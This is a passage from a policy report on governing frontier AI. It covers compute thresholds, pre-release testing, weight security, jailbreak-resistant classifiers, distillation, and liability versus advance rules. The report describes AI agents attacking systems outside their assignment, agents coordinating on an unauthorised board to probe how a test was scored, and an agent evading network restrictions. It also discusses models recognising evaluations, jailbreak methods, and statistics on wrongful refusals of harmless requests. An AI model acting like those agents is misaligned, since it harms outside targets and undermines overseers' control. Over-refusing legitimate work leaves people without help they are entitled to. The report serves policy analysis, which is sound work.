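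Better training methods make any fixed compute threshold less useful over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using about 1.3 × 10²⁵, with a range of 4 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵. The estimate uses data up to 2023, so it leaves out most of the gains from reasoning training.

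As budgets keep growing, more models cross the threshold each year, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Regulators could respond by changing the threshold or the measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that laws provide for both. SB 53 partly does this by requiring a state department to review the definitions every year from January 2027, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

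Training compute is still hard to replace as a measure because developers decide roughly how much to use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the number means much the same at every company. Epoch thinks compute can still help to choose which models to examine, even if it can't predict how capable they will be.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies that spend heavily on AI. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Companies change more slowly than models, and a legislator with no technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

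They also point out that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a rival state steal a powerful algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Or it might combine a capable agent that knows little biology with a weaker model that knows a lot. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs, by contrast, don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulating them one by one makes more sense.

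A law could instead apply only to models with proven dangerous abilities, which seems more precise but would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

A spending test is weak because dangerous models may not stay expensive. A company that copies much of its work from others, or finds a much cheaper method, could stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that a law could apply to companies that meet any one of several tests. A law that covered any company above either a compute or a spending threshold would catch both a rich start-up without revenue and a cheap model trained by a large company, but it would still miss a cheap model from a small company.

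### What tests can find

Before release, a developer can test whether a model has a dangerous ability, whether its safeguards withstand attack and whether it stays within its instructions. A test reported by The Next Web in September 2026 examined both hacking ability and whether the model stayed within its instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave OpenAI's unreleased GPT-6 Astra tasks on a simulated network, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs.

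Results like this let a developer restrict one ability and release the rest. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities, Axios reported that month, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. This is much more precise than delaying the whole model, although the refusals also affect honest security researchers.

Clean results are harder to interpret, because a model that behaves well in all of *n* independent test runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. For a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day, that would mean up to about 3,000 failures a day, even if the tests resembled real work perfectly.

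Pre-release tests often don't resemble real use, and models can sometimes detect the difference. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while humans scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Developers can unintentionally cause a similar problem. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that developers may tune a model to pass the required tests without making it safer.

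Outside testers also depend on the developer for access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that the two companies would not give AISI their next models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary programme for testing AI models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The government had not published the programme, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The US federal testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has stopped publishing its findings and has no permanent head, according to an Associated Press report in El Comercio, *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*.

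*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it hasn't specified. If so, nobody outside the government can judge how precise this control on American developers is. Those developers may also have no legal standard to meet, since ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

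### Keeping the weights from thieves

A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the developer's filters, customer checks or monitoring. Good security prevents all the misuse that would follow from such a theft and barely affects honest users, so its collateral rate is close to zero. It mainly burdens the developer's own researchers, who have to work with tighter limits on access.

A model with a trillion weights, stored in one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send in about 13 minutes. If the developer caps outgoing traffic from the servers that store the weights at 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes more than nine days, which gives staff time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun using such limits.

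How well a developer needs to protect its model weights depends on who might try to steal them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND describe five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. They thought the top level would take years to reach and would need help from national security agencies. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights but lets them choose the level of security. Even perfect security would not stop a rival from learning from the model by distillation once it is on sale.

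### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most later control. It can't recall the files, see what people ask the model or suspend an account. Others can also remove the model's safety training by fine-tuning it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model trained to refuse questions about acquiring chemical weapons. Filtering the original training data can make it harder to get such answers from the model, but only if the attacker can't supply the missing knowledge.

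A test before publication has to cover what the model could become after others alter it. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The result was weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had not rated as high-risk in either field, and only slightly better at biology than existing open models. The comparison with open models matters because withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already public.

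Open-weight models tend to catch up with closed ones within months. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, using an index that combines many tests of ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, put the gap at four to eight months.

More recent scores show a clear gap, but it is hard to express as a length of time. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined measure, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 in September 2026. SiliconANGLE reported that month that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro. None of these indexes measures danger directly, and an open model's lag in hacking could be larger or smaller than its lag in mathematics.

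Restricting a closed model can keep an ability from the public only until an open model acquires it. A six-month delay can be very useful if software companies use it to fix the flaws a new model can find, but it is less useful against a biological threat for which no defence is likely to be ready. A national ban on publishing weights would extend the delay only if foreign developers stopped publishing too, and several of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

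### The Hugging Face break-in and the pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

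METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

No customer had asked for the attack, so customer checks and refusals would not have prevented it. A rule that begins at release would not have prevented it either. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The Cato Institute, a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, concluded from such incidents that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the risks.

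Both companies then stopped some of their work:

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Most other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, until it was confident in new safeguards |

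OpenAI described the August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Accounts of the September pause differ. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that got past network restrictions during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

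These pauses stopped particular kinds of training while products already public kept running. A utility or chip seller could not have been nearly as selective. But the companies chose when to stop and when to resume. If the Press Trust of India is right, an agent got past OpenAI's restrictions again about three weeks after the company restarted its largest run, so the August safeguards were not enough.

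### A safety case before training continues

One proposal would take part of that decision away from the developer by requiring it to make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make. It could argue that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, or that its controls are strong enough to prevent one. If neither is true, it could argue that the system would behave well even though it could do harm, or rely on the judgement of another AI system that the developer has reason to trust.

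A regulator could require a new safety case at set points in training, such as each time the compute used doubles, and halt training if the case was unconvincing. This would cover dangers that release rules miss. After July 2026, OpenAI could hardly argue that comparable agents were unable to break into another company's systems. It would have to show that its controls could contain them, and investigators could test this by attacking those controls.

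Someone competent would have to judge the argument. One option is an industry-run regulator like the one American stockbrokers have. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering one for AI. In the design it describes, the body's rules would bind every frontier developer, and appeals would go to a government supervisor and then to the courts. Its members would have the expertise that the federal testing centre lacks, but they would also have an interest in lenient rules.

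The first objection to such checks is their cost. The training run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier electricity example needed about 32,000 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, stopping it for two weeks would waste about $21 million, and the loss would grow in proportion to the size of the run. The developer can recover some of the money by using the chips to serve customers. Smaller companies would find the delay and paperwork harder to absorb, and Curl and Rozenshtein warn that testing requirements can concentrate the market for this reason.

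Models that recognise tests are a more serious problem because they could behave well until training is over, which weakens any safety case that relies on good behaviour. Evidence about controls is more robust, since testers can assume the model is hostile and check whether it can do harm despite the controls. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a model's abilities are hardest to determine during training, so a regulator would often have to decide on incomplete evidence.

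A developer that pauses training also risks losing ground to rivals that continue. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. A law could solve this problem among American developers by binding all of them, but it would not bind Chinese ones. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the time by which open models trail the best closed ones is a rough measure of the leading American companies' lead. If that lead is four months, a two-week pause uses up about an eighth of it. A developer could pause that long a few times in each generation of models and stay ahead, but it would probably lose its lead if it stopped for a year, unless its rivals slowed down too.

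## How well do safeguards on a running model separate misuse from ordinary use?

Once a developer puts a model on sale, it can see how people use the model because their requests arrive on its own servers. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have published enough results to show how well developers can tell harmful requests from ordinary ones.

### What happens to a request

A commercial model can have five kinds of safeguard. The company first decides who may have an account. It may require only an email address and a payment card, or proof of identity as well. Developers also train the model to refuse certain requests. Separate AI programs called classifiers filter requests and answers by sorting text into permitted and forbidden, and can stop an answer partway through. Later, software and sometimes staff review what an account has done across many requests, and the company can restrict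 or suspend the account.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two-step filters. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or computer security. A slower model then compares the answer with OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors Astra's internal activity while it writes. If this activity suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system holds the answer back until a second check is complete.

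| Safeguard | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Name, payment details, country, sometimes employer | What the customer will ask for |
| Trained refusal | The conversation so far | Whether the user's account of themselves is true |
| Filter | The request and the answer together | What the user will do with the answer |
| Account review | Many requests over days or weeks | Requests from other accounts or to other companies |
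| Suspension | Everything the review found | Nothing new, and it can't take back earlier answers |

Someone might ask a model for a program that proves a flaw in a hospital's software is exploitable. The hospital's security staff may need that program to decide how urgently to fix the flaw, and an extortionist could use it to break in. A filter can identify the program as an attack tool but not which of them is asking for it. A reviewer has better grounds for suspicion if the same account has requested similar programs for forty unrelated companies that week, although a security consultancy might do the same.

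Companies can use what they learn from reviews to adjust the earlier checks. When OpenAI rates an account as high risk, Astra refuses a wider range of security questions from it. OpenAI also applies stricter rules to users it believes are under 18. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole product. Even so, OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool".

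### Anthropic's filters

The most detailed public tests of filters come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters trained on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The filters were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on most forbidden questions in a subject. Someone with no expertise could use one to get help with every step of a long project.

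Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To win, they had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours in total, nobody had obtained answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The team then trained a milder version against chemical weapons questions and tested it with automated attacks, including new ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86 percent of attacks succeeded without the filters and 4.4 percent with them. The filters increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. Anthropic had therefore shown that one system could withstand skilled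 human attackers and that a different one was practical to run. It later reported that participants in a bug bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A check on the model's internal activity, which takes very little computing, screens every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of them to a larger classifier, which considers the request and the answer together. Anthropic tested this system on real traffic alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It flagged 0.05 percent of the traffic for refusal and added about 1 percent to the computing required.

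The team compared four designs by paying people to attack them. It counted a weakness as serious if an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, retested | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
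| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Internal check, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and easy to measure, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found only one serious weakness in the final design, which is too few to support a precise rate. If that design were no more robust than the older one, the 198,000 attempts against it would have turned up about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The four tests also differed in other ways, such as the model behind the filter and the rewards offered. More encouragingly, nobody found an attack on the final design that worked on all eight questions, whereas four attacks on the older design did. But the testers were paid volunteers,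 who aren't the most capable attackers. Outside experts with automated tools did find universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, though it took substantial effort.

Anthropic says the refusal rate improved by 87 percent, which is correct when measured from the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper. When the team retested the older design, however, it refused only 0.073 percent, and measured from that figure the improvement is about one-third. The third design refused slightly less than the final one.

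Most refused requests are probably harmless, because real requests for weapons help are rare, and some users probably get more of these mistaken refusals than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that the internal check, when used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers. A chemist could therefore be refused far more often than the average suggests, while someone who uses the model to plan holidays may never be refused.

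Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks that worked on the older design cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74 percent to 32 percent with one attack and 49 percent with the other. An attacker who couldn't check the answers would have to accept many more errors. The difference between the two scores suggests that a better attack might preserve more of the model's ability.

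### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025, on questions about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes, because a publicly known jailbreak still worked. The second required a new jailbreak and took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as much effort. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

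Seven hours of an expert's time might cost $1,400 at an assumed $200 an hour, which would not deter a government or a well-funded criminal group. It could stop a novice working alone. But a novice can use a jailbreak that an expert has published, so the protection also depends on how quickly the company finds and blocks it.

AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested for that report, and safeguards had improved very unevenly. The same model could be much easier to break on subjects other than biology, and some recent systems still failed against basic, publicly available jailbreaks. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well they resisted attack. AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into it.

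That effort can be expensive. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing its previous flagship, according to the *GPT-5.6* system card. Small companies could not easily match this, and large companies might decide not to spend that much.

Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 AISI published a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert labour may become a poor measure of how difficult an attack is, because a program can repeat the search on each new model.

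For Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to unlock forbidden help without badly weakening the model. OpenAI's own automated search found new ways to get help with attack programs, and the company says it has since taken steps against them. The search had access to the model's reasoning and internal safety rules, which an outside attacker would not have.

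### Wrongful refusals in the 2026 models

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's two recent flagship models with their safeguards on, using one set of biology requests that the models should refuse and another that they should answer.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (reach) | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests refused (collateral rate) | 1.0% | 4.7% |
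| Reach ÷ collateral rate | 66 | 18 |

Astra stops more misuse than Sol but is less selective. OpenAI increased reach by 16.7 percentage points, but the collateral rate also rose by 3.7 points, so the additional refusals were only about 4.5 times as likely to affect any given harmful request as any given harmless one. The change could still be worthwhile, given the damage a biological weapon can do.

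These rates come from test questions, and real traffic contains a different mix of requests. But in OpenAI's own biology test, wrongful refusals by the model alone also rose, from 1.1 percent for Sol to 2.2 percent for Astra. Across a wider range of sensitive subjects, however, OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests. The additional wrongful refusals therefore seem to affect people who work in biology.

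Security researchers face a similar problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so Sol's score understates how well it would do against ordinary misuse. OpenAI warned customers that its safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and that they may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones with no obvious connection to security.

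Refusals on sensitive subjects can also hinder people who have no specialist need. Curl and Rozenshtein note that over-cautious models become less useful for teaching and research, and cite a study in which models refused clearly safe questions merely for mentioning a sensitive topic.

### Access for verified professionals

A company can avoid some of these mistakes by finding out who is asking. OpenAI does this for security work through a programme called Daybreak. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity. An approved user gets a more permissive setting called Daybreak Blue, though OpenAI keeps monitoring the account.

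OpenAI measured the difference on tasks that defenders legitimately need. When asked to write programs proving that an attacker could exploit a known flaw, Astra completed 2.4 percent of the tasks under the standard safeguards and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue. On simulated attacks like those companies commission against themselves, completion rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. The only change was in what OpenAI allowed that class of user to do. Without a separate tier, OpenAI would have had to either turn away almost all defenders who make such requests or help any attacker who made them.

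In another test, which covered arbitrary hacking requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent even with the permissive Daybreak Blue setting. OpenAI therefore isn't treating a verified identity as permission for everything, which matters because a real security professional may have bad intentions or a thief may take over the account. Individual members have to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

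Anthropic sells Claude Fable to the public but restricts access to Claude Mythos. It kept the first Mythos, announced in April 2026, off the market because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Anthropic warned in its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Google now also restricts its most capable settings for security work to a separate tier.

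Tiers of this kind favour people whom the company finds easy to verify. OpenAI's biology programme accepts organisations, so a researcher between jobs has no obvious way to join. OpenAI also restricts access from places it considers high risk, although hospitals and banks there face the same criminals as those elsewhere. Governments have unequal access too. According to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test the first Mythos. Other countries had to rely on what AISI published six days after the announcement.

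These inequalities can last for a while, because companies widen access in stages. If defenders with early access find flaws in widely used software and the vendors fix them, the delay also helps people outside the programme. But nobody inside the programme is likely to look for flaws in a small company's own systems.

Verification also reduces privacy. A security researcher has to give the company proof of identity, which it can connect to a record of every weakness the researcher asked about. That record would be valuable to a thief or a hostile government. An independent body could confirm someone's profession without passing on their name, which would reduce the danger but make it harder to investigate a suspicious account.

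### Harmful work in harmless pieces

Filters check one conversation at a time, but a dangerous project may consist of many requests that are each acceptable. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of Astra's safeguards that a user can combine permitted steps across conversations, accounts, products and tools. A reviewer who sees the whole sequence might recognise the project, but if the user spreads the work over three companies, each company sees only part of it.

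Better review requires companies to keep and connect more of what people write. Some business customers pay for a promise that OpenAI will not retain their data. OpenAI could refuse to serve customers on such terms, but hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want them. Some software sends requests with no identifier linking them, and OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions by the model can't join these requests into a single history or pause the work. A review for misuse by people would presumably have the same problem. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that people tell chatbots intimate details about their lives, so keeping everyone's conversations to catch a few criminals would expose a lot of private material.

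Safeguards also cover only the models of companies that apply them. A user whom OpenAI refuses can try a rival with weaker filters, or run an open-weight model with none. AISI's tests show that defences can differ greatly between companies, so the overall effect of safeguards may be much smaller than that measured on the best-protected model. Safeguards are most useful for abilities that only a few leading models have. AISI calls the time before other models catch up an "adaptation buffer".

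### Distillation

Distillation shortens that interval. A rival developer sends a model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model can acquire some of the original's abilities without its filters and account checks, which run on the first company's servers.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so its checks on new accounts had failed thousands of times.

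The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused. They also don't show how much the rival models improved, since a small number of well-chosen exchanges can improve a model more than a million that cover what it can already do.

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, which a programmer who uses Claude all day could reach within a few weeks. The content of the requests is also of little help in identifying misuse, because someone copying a model's coding ability asks it to write code, as millions of honest customers do. Filters for dangerous subjects are not meant to stop such requests. Anthropic can find the evidence only by examining many customers' accounts together for connections such as shared network addresses and similar patterns of use.

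Some honest customers produce similar patterns. A bank testing a new chatbot may send thousands of nearly identical questions from several accounts, and so may a university comparing models. A company may use Claude's answers to train a small program that sorts its own email. Whether that counts as misuse depends on the contract and on what the company builds, and a provider can't tell either from the questions. A strict limit on requests per account would stop these customers along with the rival developers, though a campaign spread over enough accounts could stay below it.

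In April the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign organisations, mainly Chinese ones, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised in a memo to share information with American developers, help them coordinate and explore ways to hold those responsible accountable. Sharing information could help considerably, since a campaign divided among several developers looks smaller to each of them. The memo itself imposed no penalties. A government could go further by putting an accused developer on an export blacklist, which would hurt it much more than losing its accounts. Officials would first need to be confident in the evidence, which comes largely from the developer's competitors.

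Developers can also make their models' answers less useful for training, for example by hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning and showing only a summary, but honest users then lose a way to check how the model reached its answer. Stricter identity checks would make fraudulent accounts more expensive, but every new customer would have to give up some privacy. Suspending the fraudulent accounts stops further copying, but the rival keeps the answers it has already collected.

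## What can a regulator know at each point, and how soon?

Anthropic could find the accounts that were copying Claude because it held the records, and everyone else had to rely on its version of events. Governments often have to rely on companies in the same way. They can wait for better evidence before they intervene, but by then it may be much harder to change anything.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. Genus and Stirling quote the rest of his argument in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Planners in 1900, for example, could have designed cities around transport other than cars, but they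 had little idea what mass car ownership would do. By the time they knew, millions of people lived in suburbs they could reach only by car.

### Rules before harm or liability after it

A government can set safety rules in advance or let victims sue after harm occurs. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that affect which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, how likely that party is to be sued, and what each system costs to run.

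Liability has the advantage when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because it lets the companies choose their own precautions. AI developers usually know more about their models than officials do. A post for the Institute for Law & AI adds that courts can apply liability before society agrees on how dangerous AI is. An agency that approves products, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, has to decide which risks are acceptable while experts still disagree.

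But liability can also reduce what developers know. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. An internal memo about a danger could help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about it. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law as the main basis for AI lawsuits, but concludes that government bodies or neutral experts also need the power to check how developers investigate risks.

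Shavell's second condition favours advance rules for the worst harms. A company is "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that large firms can be too. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American agencies use, the damages would be $10 trillion. Suppose the company could pay $500 billion and the disaster had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. Preventing it would be worth up to $10 billion a year to society but only $500 million to the company.

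Noema's article proposes punitive damages to close this gap. A court could impose them after a smaller accident that exposed the same danger, while the company could still pay. Another remedy is compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a reason to demand better safety. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that this would work for most AI risks, because it has worked badly for computer security. Insurers there relied on questionnaires and set most premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, so customers with better security got little discount. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes avoided recording which safeguards had failed, because a plaintiff might use the information.

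Many people harmed by AI will also never sue. Schwarcz and Wolff note that if a criminal uses a model to write malware, the victim may never learn that AI played a part. Curl and Rozenshtein add that some harms are large in total but too small for any one person to justify a lawsuit. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that gaps in the evidence systematically disadvantage those who do sue.

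The cost of running each system depends on how many parties it covers. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), only about half the money awarded in American injury lawsuits reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the administrative scheme for vaccine injuries. Regulation costs money even if no harm occurs, but supervising five or ten leading developers is fairly cheap. Supervising millions of users in advance would be extremely expensive, so it makes more sense to act after harm occurs.

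Shavell's conditions therefore support advance rules for catastrophic risks at the developer, and liability for ordinary harms further downstream. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) finds that using both is generally better than choosing one, because regulators lack knowledge and companies may escape paying for the harm they cause. Curl and Rozenshtein would also consider how fast a harm happens and whether it is reversible. For example, a court can compensate someone for a wrongly refused loan, but it can't rerun an election after a fake video has misled voters.

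### Who holds which facts

Advance rules work only if officials can learn what they need in time. The delays and ratings below are rough judgements.

| Fact | Who has it first | How soon a regulator could have it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips a buyer gets | Chip seller | Before shipment, if the sale needs a licence | High at first, lower after resale |
| Who rents the chips | Data-centre operator | Days to months after asking | Depends on the operator's honesty |
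| A site's size and power supply | Utility, planning authority | Months or years before the site opens | High for large sites |
| What the training data contains | Developer | At release in the EU, as a summary | Low for dangerous details |
| Compute used in training | Developer, cloud company | Within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold | Fairly high if someone audits it |
| A model's abilities | Developer, outside testers | Before release, if the developer shares its results | Medium, because tests can miss abilities |
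| What customers ask a hosted model | Company serving the model | After the company notices a problem and reports it | High for the words, low for the purpose |
| What people do with an open-weight model | The user | After a victim or investigator finds out, if ever | Low |

The earliest facts officials can get are mostly quantities, which are hard to fake on a large scale but reveal little about harm. Evidence of conduct and intent is much more relevant, but it usually starts out in a private company's records or on a user's own computer.

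Better records could improve what regulators know at the upstream control points. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry that could track AI chips after their first sale, and a requirement that developers and cloud companies report training compute. They also discuss ways to monitor what chips are doing without exposing customers' data. Officials would not learn what a user intends from any of these measures.

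### How the information reaches governments

Governments have several ways to get information from developers, but as of early December 2026 only some are in force.

| Source of information | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | Reports of large training runs and clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
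| EU AI Act | Notice of models above the compute threshold; reports of serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | First incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In use, but voluntary |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Applies from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits | Applies from January 2027 |
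| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts working inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Promised in September 2026 |
| White House accord | External auditors at six technology companies | Signed in September 2026, voluntary |

Before Trump revoked Biden's order, the Commerce Department had proposed collecting quarterly reports that also covered a company's plans for the next six months, which would have given officials advance notice of large training runs. The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips now requires checks on who uses large clusters in places such as Malaysia, but no federal rule requires equivalent checks for a cluster in Texas.

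SB 53 requires developers to report some of the missing information, though its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also regularly give the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Schwarcz and Wolff support this emphasis on reporting because many AI incidents otherwise stay secret. But SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, which gives large developers little financial reason to comply.

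Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models without waiting for a report, run its own evaluations and fine developers that don't cooperate. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials still need some idea of what to ask for.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends an American database of AI incidents, modelled on the system through which pilots and others report aviation safety problems. That system keeps reporters' identities confidential and offers them some protection from penalties. Similar terms might encourage AI companies to report near misses they would otherwise hide for fear of lawsuits, but victims could lose evidence they need.

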